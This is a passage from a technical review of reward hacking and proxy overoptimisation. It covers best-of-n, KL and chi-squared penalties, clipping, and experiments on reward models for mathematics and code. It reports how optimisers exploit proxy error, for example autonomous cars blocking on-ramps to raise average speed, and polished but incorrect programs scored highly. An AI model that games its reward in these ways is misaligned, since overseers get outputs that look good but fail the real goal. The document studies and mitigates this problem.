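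Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift" and prove a general version for best-of-n. They assume that the true value V is bounded and that the error is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation that varies continuously with V. If the standard deviation is largest at a single true value, the true value of the selected sample tends to that value as n grows, whether it is good or bad. This happens because the log-probability of an extreme score s contains a term in s² whose coefficient depends only on the standard deviation, while the true value itself first appears in the term proportional to s.

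If the reviewer's errors grow in proportion to the size of a plan's true value, best-of-n tends to the plan with the most extreme true value. This is the worst plan when its harm exceeds the best plan's benefit, and the best plan when the benefit is larger.

Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a true value that is exponential with mean 1, with errors that tend to be larger when the true value is lower. In one version, the error's marginal distribution is Pareto with index 2. If the error were independent of the true value, conditioning would return the average true value to its base mean of 1. With dependence, the true value falls towards its minimum of 0 instead, and averages about 0.0025 at a threshold of 20. They also find that a lighter error tail makes the true value fall faster in this family, so the general advice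 to prefer light-tailed errors can fail when the errors depend on the true value.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives catastrophic outcomes without relying on tails. In its model, true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a very capable agent chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare this policy with an uninformed one, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They argue that, under their conditions, a proxy avoids outcomes like the latter only if it contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward.

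This models outright maximisation rather than selection from a base distribution, but we can relate the two by treating random policies as the base. Competent policies that reach extreme outcomes are then extremely rare, and most of those outcomes are bad. True value and error are strongly dependent, which is how the result can be worse than random behaviour. Best-of-n with a moderate n would almost never find such a policy, because it multiplies any policy's probability by at most n. Marklund and colleagues likewise find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes.

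*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes remain possible even for proxies that satisfy strong alignment guarantees. The paper includes the caveat that, on an optimistic reading, its result shows only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how common they are. Estimating their probability would require a prior distribution over proxies. One candidate given in the paper is a prior that favours simple functions, because trained models tend to have that bias.

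## Other penalties and transformations for heavy-tailed scores

The KL penalty fails for heavy-tailed scores because it only lightly penalises making very rare options much more likely. Two possible repairs are to penalise large density ratios more heavily or to compress the scores before optimising them.

### Which tails each penalty can handle

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the base average of (w − 1)², which equals the base average of w² minus 1. (Some papers use half of this.) Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the score under the base distribution. Because w averages 1, the gain in expected score is the base average of (w − 1)(U − μ), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

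gain in expected score ≤ σ × √χ².

A limit on χ² therefore bounds the expected score whenever the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, no such bound exists.

Capping the density ratio w requires an even weaker assumption, that the base mean is finite. If w never exceeds k and scores are nonnegative, the expected score is at most k times the base mean.

| Limit on | Expected score is bounded if the base score has | Pareto index required | Best density ratio |
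|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | a finite M(β) for some β above 0 | none is enough | exponential in the score |
| χ² | a finite variance | above 2 | linear above a cutoff |
| Largest density ratio | a finite mean | above 1 | flat above a threshold |

A Pareto score with index 3 shows the difference between the first two rows. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a score above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³. This raises the expected score by 15. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but the χ² divergence is about a million.

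The three limits are nested. If w never exceeds k, then χ² is at most k − 1, and if χ² is at most k − 1, the KL divergence is at most log k. Conditioning on the top 1% reaches all three limits for k = 100. However, the limits differ greatly in how well they protect against a disaster with a base probability of one in a million. Its probability can rise to 0.01% under a density ratio limit of 100, to 1% under a χ² limit of 99, and to 38% under a KL limit of log 100, or 4.61 nats.

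The linear density ratio in the table comes from maximising the expected score minus (η/2) × χ², where η sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, U − η(w − 1) must be the same for every option with positive probability, since otherwise moving a little probability between options would help. Hence

w = max(0, (U − c)/η),

where the cutoff c makes w average 1. Linear weights reduce the index of a Pareto tail by one. If the base score has index 3, the selected score has index 2, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. Flat weights leave the index unchanged.

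### The harm bound

The caps on the density ratio also limit harm that the score ignores. Best-of-n can multiply the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm by at most n, and conditioning on the top fraction α can multiply it by at most 1/α, even if someone designed the score to favour harmful options.

The bound is useless when n times the base cost is unacceptable. If one plan in 1,000 is disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster under best-of-1,000 is 100%, and the actual probability is 63% if the disastrous plans have the highest ratings. Using the bound also requires knowing the base cost, which is hard to estimate when disasters are rare. If m random plans are all harmless, one can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/m. To be 95% confident that the rate under best-of-1,000 is below 1%, one therefore needs about 300,000 random plans, all harmless.

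For an agent that makes a series of decisions, the caps multiply, so choosing from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. The bound also assumes that an option is equally harmful no matter how often people choose it. A trade that is harmless when one firm makes it might crash the market if every firm's optimiser selected it.

### Chi-squared regularisation

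In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the chi-squared divergence to relate proxy gains to true gains. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward under a base policy's behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. But a policy that maximises average speed makes autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves faster while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

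Their main theorem states that, with both gains measured in base standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

For a short proof, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, selection can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

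A stronger result holds for weak selection if one can choose any distribution over options and scores have a minimum. As long as the linear density ratio is positive for every option, true value rises by exactly r × √χ² standard deviations. This holds for any joint distribution of score and true value with finite variances, even if the error is heavy-tailed.

An agent in an environment cannot choose its distribution so freely, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee an improvement. But if the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, so the theorem can be used as a test. The test requires an estimate of r, which requires some measurements of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

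Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of states a policy visits and actions it takes. The usual KL penalty compares the policy's choices in each state with those of the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its choices, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

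In this simulation, what was penalised mattered much more than which divergence was used. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Penalising divergence in occupancy over states and actions improved it to −47.6 thousand with chi-squared and −48.9 thousand with KL. Penalising divergence in the policy's choices gave −74.8 thousand with chi-squared and −73.4 thousand with KL. With no penalty, true reward fell to −599 thousand.

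For a language model that answers single prompts, the two kinds of penalty perform about equally well. Over five training runs, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared, 16.81 with KL and 9.16 without a penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base model. The difference between chi-squared and KL is within the noise, since the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The results use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer who could not observe the true reward would have to guess.

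### Inference-time pessimism

One can also apply a chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a selection procedure can do when its reward model is imperfect. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on samples from the base model. The paper compares the procedure with a better policy, whose coverage C is 1 plus its χ² divergence from the base model. A large C means the better policy relies on answers the base model rarely gives. The regret is the better policy's true reward minus the procedure's.

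Huang and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4. Best-of-n generally cannot match this rate. For best-of-n, the base average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), which is at most n, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the winner's average error is at most ε√n. They construct problems in which the regret grows as ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a good answer but also increases the possible error. Even with the best n, the regret can be of order ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small. Best-of-n does better if the density ratio of the better policy has a moderate upper bound.

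Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the linear weights above in two steps:

1. Draw n answers and find the cutoff c for which the weights (U − c)/η, with negative values set to zero, average 1 over the batch.
2. Go through a set of sampled answers and accept each one with probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

The largest weight is at most about R_max/η, so the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/η. For an exponential tilt sampled the same way, the number can grow exponentially with R_max/η.

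With η = ε/√C, the regret is of order ε√C, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and C is 4, this is 0.02, compared with about 0.07 for best-of-n at its best n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also holds however large n gets, because η alone sets the strength of selection and further draws only improve the approximation to a fixed distribution. Soft best-of-n also approaches a fixed distribution when rewards are bounded, but Huang and colleagues cite their earlier proof that an exponential tilt can fail to achieve the guarantee at every β. Setting η correctly requires ε and C, which users usually don't know.

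Tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per question gave mixed results. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, pessimism raised accuracy on university-level mathematics and chemistry questions by 14.3%, compared with 7.6% for best-of-n, with margins of error of five to six points. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model on school mathematics, best-of-n was slightly ahead, with gains of 13.1% against 12.4%. The setup favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best η for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They suggest that best-of-n should be close to optimal when answers are marked only right or wrong.

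### Best-of-Tails

If an exponential density ratio suits some prompts and a linear one suits others, a procedure could choose between them by looking at the scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do this with the Tsallis divergence of order p,

(base average of w^p − 1)/(p − 1).

The divergence of order p equals χ² at p = 2 and tends to the KL divergence as p approaches 1. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit on this divergence bounds the expected score if the score has a finite moment of order p/(p − 1). This means the second moment must be finite for p = 2, the third for p = 1.5 and the eleventh for p = 1.1. A lognormal score has finite moments of every order, so a limit on the divergence bounds its expected value for any p above 1, although a limit on the KL divergence does not.

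Best-of-Tails scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each sampled answer a weight of

(1 + (p − 1)U/λ)^(1/(p − 1)),

where λ sets the strength of selection. This is close to exp(U/λ) when p is near 1, and linear when p = 2. To choose p for a prompt, the procedure takes about √n of the highest scores and applies the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of tail shape, to their distances from the maximum of 1. The result is a number κ, and p = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts. A typical prompt therefore gets p = 1.5 whatever the reward model, so the method responds only to how a prompt compares with others.

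Hsu and colleagues call a score heavy-tailed when κ is large, which means many answers score near the maximum. This is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning, in which rare scores lie far above the ordinary ones. In their model, the probability that a score lies within a distance g of the maximum is g^(1/κ). At κ = 4, 32% of answers score above 0.99, while at κ = 0.25 only one in 100 million does.

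Dividing the earlier Pareto score, which has a ceiling of 10,000, by 10,000 puts nearly all scores close to 0, and a typical batch of 1,024 gives κ of about 0.0006. With κ₀ = 0.1, which Hsu and colleagues use in one of their tests, p is about 1.006. Best-of-Tails would therefore treat this heavy-tailed score as light-tailed and use almost exponential weights, the choice that handles such scores worst.

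They argue that large κ calls for linear weights by comparing upper bounds on regret, but the actual regrets may be ordered differently. Their formula also omits the cutoff c. At p = 2 the weights are proportional to λ + U, so if scores average 0.5, no answer's probability can more than double, however small λ is. With the cutoff, the true chi-squared optimum becomes arbitrarily selective as the penalty shrinks. Some of the caution they attribute to the chi-squared penalty therefore comes from omitting the cutoff.

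Hsu and colleagues tested three language models and four reward models on three benchmarks with checkable answers: 1,319 school mathematics problems, about 200 university-level questions and 512 competition problems. They also ran a test on 805 open-ended prompts, with another reward model as the judge. For the checkable tasks, they generated 4,096 answers per prompt, drew batches of 1 to 1,024 from them and averaged the results over 10 trials.

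They report that best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lose accuracy as batches grow, while linear weights stop improving early. Best-of-Tails beat the other methods with Mistral-7B and a 2-billion-parameter reward model on competition problems. It only matched best-of-n with Llama-3-3B on university-level questions, and behaved like the linear rule with Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics. They plot these results but give no table of accuracies, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They also warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be misleading when the score distribution has several peaks.

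### Clipping, squashing and ranks

Transforming the score leaves the KL penalty in place but changes what the optimiser maximises. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The transformation has to apply to each score separately because, as described earlier, a bounded function of the expected score has the opposite effect.

Clipping replaces every score above a limit b with b. The exponential tilt then exists at every β, and its density ratio never exceeds 1/α, where α is the fraction of the base distribution that scores at least b. As β grows, the tilt approaches conditioning on a score of at least b. A smooth squashing function such as a sigmoid also gives a tilt at every β, but higher scores still map to higher values, with differences that shrink as the scores rise.

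Taking logarithms is milder. The logarithm of a lognormal score is normal, so tilting is possible for every β. For a Pareto score with index a, the logarithm is exponential with rate a, so β must be below a.

Replacing scores with their quantiles works for any continuous distribution. The density ratio is then at most β/(1 − exp(−β)), which is close to β for a strong tilt. (Using the log-quantile instead gives best-of-n.)

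These transformations substantially reduce the expected payoff when the true payoff is itself heavy-tailed, as it may be in stock trading. Suppose a firm can measure the profit of each trading strategy perfectly, and profits in thousands of dollars have a Pareto distribution with index 1.5. The best of 1,000 strategies earns about 268 on average. If the firm clips the measurements at 50 and picks at random among the strategies tied for the highest score, it earns about 144 on average. If it clips them at 10, it earns about 30.

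Replacing profits with ranks does not change which of 1,000 strategies is best, but it distorts the trade-off against a KL penalty. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th raises profit from about 22 to 100 but the quantile by only 0.009.

Clipping daily profits can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Suppose one strategy earns 2 every day, while another loses 1 on 99 days out of 100 and earns 1,000 on the other. The second earns about 9 a day on average, but appears to earn only 0.01 if daily profits are clipped at 100. Clipping losses is more dangerous because it can make a losing strategy look profitable. A strategy that earns 3 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other loses about 7 a day on average, but appears to earn about 2 if losses are clipped at 100.

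Whether to clip therefore depends on whether extreme scores come from true value or from error. Clipping discards most of the optimiser's possible gain if they come from true value, but very little if they come from error. We can't tell which from the distribution of scores, because either could produce the same heavy tail.

### Extreme scores can still be uninformative

All these methods can produce a well-defined distribution with a finite expected score, but they cannot make an extreme score better evidence of true value. In the earlier example of plans that succeed half the time, if the reviewer's independent error is instead Pareto with index 3, the rating has finite variance, so an optimum exists for every chi-squared budget.

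| χ² | Expected rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 342 | 13.8 | 61% |
| 3,381 | 28.9 | 55% |

Up to χ² = 1, the density ratio is linear over the whole range of ratings, and the success rate rises as the correlation of 0.5 predicts. With larger budgets, low-rated plans get no weight, and selection depends increasingly on the extreme ratings. Beyond χ² of about 3, the success rate falls back towards 50%, while the expected rating keeps rising. The penalty helps here because it can keep selection weak, but we can't tell from the ratings alone where to stop. Choosing a clipping limit poses the same problem. With the Pareto error of index 2 from the previous section, strong tilting gives a success rate of about 80% when clipping at 2, but about 55% when clipping at 10.

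Choosing the right strength requires information about true value. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, obtain it from 200 questions with known answers. They tilt a model's answers by a reward and choose β to maximise accuracy on those questions, while also adjusting how much weight the model's own probabilities get. In a test on multiple-choice questions about images, they used artificial rewards that favoured the right answer with varying reliability. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best β was negative, so a high reward counted against an answer. With this β, accuracy on 4,041 other questions improved.

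This correction works when the reward is unreliable in the same way at all scores. If the reward is accurate at ordinary scores but misleading at the top, a positive β is wrong at the top and a negative β is wrong everywhere else. A small calibration set may also miss the problem, since 200 random answers have only a 2% chance of including one from the top 0.01%.

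## Measurements on reward models and real optimisers

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring how true value changes as selection gets stronger requires the true value of a very large number of texts, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

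Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy and method, the curves were

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·log d).

The best-of-n curve is a gain of ad minus a loss of bd², where d = √KL. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at n = 100, the curve would return to zero at 14.5 nats, or about 5 million draws. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

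Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, although the formula has no derivation.

Proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, as they would under exponential tilting if they were normally distributed, though no simple formula fitted them well. If true value and error were independent and normal, the gold score would also keep rising linearly with √KL. It fell, so at least one of those assumptions must be false. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to texts unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

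Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by the score of a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

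### The divergence that reinforcement learning spends

Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did at the same scores. Best-of-n's divergence grows like log n because every candidate comes from the original model. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

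These trained policies must therefore have been far from any exponential tilt. For a given expected proxy score, the tilt has the lowest possible KL divergence from the initial policy, so its KL is no higher than that of best-of-n. By the identity used earlier to derive the tilt, a policy with the same expected score as a tilt diverges from that tilt by exactly the difference between their KL divergences from the initial policy. The large KL gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same score is therefore a lower bound on the trained policy's divergence from the tilt.

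Most of the runs had no KL penalty, so there was no particular reason for them to end near the tilt. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the proxy score at a given divergence rose, as the theory predicts, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Extra KL divergence need not affect either score. Suppose a model opens 1% of its answers with a certain polite phrase, and training makes it open every answer that way. This adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, of KL divergence, but readers may not care. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise.

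Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. If the policy has a divergence budget of K nats and the training data contain M comparisons, then

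gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K is the one derived earlier for normal scores. The limit from M arises because the data give information only about the responses they contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to this limit by comparing every pair within a small set of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank 774 responses completely. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

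The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The test of each proxy used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and its result was the highest average gold reward over all values of n up to 8,192.

With the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57% and a curve in √M explained 80%. Exponential tilting gave almost the same fits as best-of-n. Across model sizes, and with about a third of the labels flipped by simulated noise, the √(log M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the experiments without noise.

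The evidence against fast growth in M is strong, but the evidence for √(log M) is weaker. √(log M) fitted better with the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. However, a plain log M explained 99.0% with the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to separate because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M over this range, departing from one by at most about 4% of its total rise.

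The number of prompts grew with M. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave the proxy a single training update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues implemented tilting by reweighting the 8,192 stored responses in proportion to exp(β × proxy score), without training a policy. The agreement between best-of-n and tilting is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The similar curves are also unsurprising, because earlier calculations showed that the two methods give similar results when scores are roughly normal.

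The theory also does not explain why gold reward eventually falls. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward, and extra optimisation cannot lower it. Gold reward would fall only if the proxy were wrong in some more systematic way.

### The tails of reward model scores

The results on catastrophic Goodhart depend on the far tail of the score distribution, which is hard to see in average curves. Kwa and colleagues examined this tail directly for two small open reward models.

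| Reward model | Texts scored | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Roughly normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens long | Roughly normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Heavier than normal, otherwise unclear |

A Q–Q plot sets the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution at the same ranks. The points lie on a straight line if the reference fits, and bend upwards at the right-hand end if the scores' upper tail is heavier than the reference's. For the texts by Llama, the plot against an exponential distribution bent downwards, which indicates a light tail.

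They also used the Hill estimator, which averages log(score/threshold) over the scores above a threshold. For a Pareto tail with index a, the average is 1/a at every threshold, so the estimate should level off, but it did not for the Llama texts.

The random-token scores from Starling were harder to interpret. One outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high scores but fluctuated at lower ones, and Kwa and colleagues consider it consistent with a light tail. A stable estimate of 0.20 would mean a Pareto index of 5, but 30,000 exponential scores would also give about 0.20 when computed from the top 500, and about 0.13 from the top 30.

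The Hill estimator is also difficult to apply to reward models because their scores have no natural zero. The estimator averages the logarithm of each score's ratio to a threshold, over the scores above that threshold. For Pareto scores of index 2 and a threshold of 10, this average is 0.5. Adding 100 to every score and to the threshold reduces it to 0.08, although the shape of the tail is the same.

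Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, because a chat model is a more sensible base distribution than random tokens. This is reasonable, but 16,000 texts provide little information about very rare scores. A group of texts with a combined probability of one in 10,000 has a 20% chance of not appearing in the sample. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for extreme scores and found none large enough for the low-divergence policies in their theorem to raise the average score much, though they could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

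Aouad and colleagues report newer measurements, but of gold scores. They examined four prompts with 8,192 responses each. None of the four score distributions was exactly normal, and all had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Four prompts are too few to generalise from.

### Why light-tailed scores do not settle the matter

The tail of the error determines whether catastrophic Goodhart can occur, but the error is harder to measure than the score. If the error is independent of true value, a light-tailed score implies that large positive errors have a light tail too, because an option of ordinary value with a huge error would have a huge score. Such scores would appear in the sample as often as the errors occur.

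This argument fails without independence. Suppose a reward model scores programs between −3 and 3, and a few programs contain a flaw that would cost millions of dollars. If the model misses the flaw and gives such a program a 2, the error is enormous but the score is ordinary. The errors could therefore have a very heavy tail even though the scores are normal. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that score and error can differ in this way, but consider it unusual and do not expect it in practice.

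Even a light-tailed error does not guarantee a good outcome if it depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues use this to explain an apparent conflict between their results and those of Gao and colleagues. If errors were light-tailed and independent, optimisation should not have lowered the gold score, yet it did. They think the texts with the largest errors probably also have features that make them bad. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

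Measuring the error directly requires a true value for each text. Tasks with checkable answers provide one, so researchers can measure how often the top-scored answers are correct without estimating the tail of the error.

### Tests on mathematics and code

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory of best-of-n in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of true value, nine types of error and six levels of correlation between score and true value. They ran each setting up to n = 512. In 24 of the 54 settings where true value was uniformly distributed, the true value of the selected sample peaked and then clearly fell. These 24 were exactly the settings where the error had a Student t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, so none had normal or Laplace errors.

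A higher correlation delayed the fall in true value but did not prevent it. For Student t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. Another 12 simulations used normal errors whose size depended on true value. In one of them, the score ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time, but true value still fell as n grew.

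Simulations of this kind confirm the calculations but don't show which errors real reward models make. To study those errors, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of answers known to be correct or incorrect. It contains 32 answers to each prompt from each of four language models, on five types of task. They studied 13 reward models on each type. To find problems among high-scoring answers, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers to each prompt with the average accuracy of all 32.

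In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four answers were better than average. The six exceptions were all on a test of Python programming.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
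| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

For four of the six reward models, a random program is more likely to be correct than the one the reward model picks. The evidence for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B is weaker, because the benefit of limiting n was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Most of these reward models rank programs no better than chance, so the problem extends beyond extreme scores. Overall ranking accuracy was therefore almost as good as the accuracy of the top four at predicting where a limit on n would help. The wrong programs near the top tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse correctly and include documentation.

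Kwa and colleagues found that the reward model Starling-7B gave Llama's texts scores that looked normally distributed. The two groups used different texts, but the comparison shows that a reassuring score distribution is weak evidence that high scores are correct.

The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. Eurus-7B's top choices were 13 points more accurate than average among programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate among programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A safe value of n therefore depends on the reward model, the base distribution and the task.

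Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a limit on n and tested it on the other half. In the six programming cases, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with n = 32. Soft best-of-n applied to the ranks of the scores did equally well. In several of these cases the right limit is n = 1, which means not using the reward model.

They also studied larger pools of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school ones. Four reward models scored the answers to both sets, with and without the question, giving 16 combinations. Accuracy clearly fell as n grew in only one of these. With Tulu-3 8B on the competition problems without the question, it peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points).

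With the question included, performance with the same reward model peaked at n = 64 and did not clearly fall afterwards. The missing question probably does not fully explain the fall in the answer-only test. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, the fall shrank to an insignificant 0.8 points. The answer-only test had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and this unfamiliar format may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. Best-of-n can therefore fail on mathematics, but this failure occurred under conditions that a careful developer would avoid.

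### What a finite pool can show

A rise in accuracy all the way to n = 256 does not justify using n = 100,000, however well one analyses the pool. This is because a defect far up in the tail barely affects best-of-n until n is large enough to reach it.

Gui and colleagues prove that for any measured curve, pool size and margin of error, another possible curve matches the measured one within that margin at every n up to the pool size. On this other curve, true value returns to its average under the base distribution at larger n.

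In their simulations with Student t errors of 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at n = 512 at every correlation they tried. The theory implies that it must eventually return to its base mean, but the return is too slow to predict from the simulated data.

A measured fall in average true value does not show what happens at larger n either. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, if true value is bounded and nonnegative, its average under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as n grows. This seems to need a further assumption. Suppose answers are correct only if their score lies between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top 1 in 100,000. The success rate is then about 10% at n = 1, 91% at n = 100, 10% at n = 10,000 and almost 100% at n = 1,000,000. As explained earlier, the claim holds if true value has at most one turning point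 as the score increases.

Estimates beyond the pool require extrapolation. Gao and colleagues extrapolated successfully from 1,000 to 60,000 draws, which shows that this can work. But it assumes that nothing new happens among the rarer answers, and one cannot test that assumption with the data.

### Do real optimisers follow any of these rules?

Best-of-n exactly describes a procedure used in practice. It is harder to tell whether any of the three rules describes training, which is how developers do most of their optimisation.

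One objection is that training cannot practically reach the tilt exactly. Sampling the next token from the tilt requires a sum over every possible completion of the text, as Khalaf and colleagues point out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ completions. Training replaces the sum with estimates from a limited number of samples, and the divergence that reinforcement learning reached in the experiments by Gao and colleagues shows how far from the tilt it can end.

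Training also has inductive biases, meaning that some changes in behaviour are easier to learn than others. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one text changes the probabilities of many others. Two texts with equal scores can therefore have very different density ratios, whereas under all three rules their ratios would be equal.

Because of this, training can break a correlation between score and true value that selection would preserve. Suppose a model's more confident-sounding answers also tend to be more accurate. If a rater rewards confidence, choosing the highest-scoring answers will also select for accuracy. Training might instead change only the tone, which would raise the scores without making the answers more accurate.

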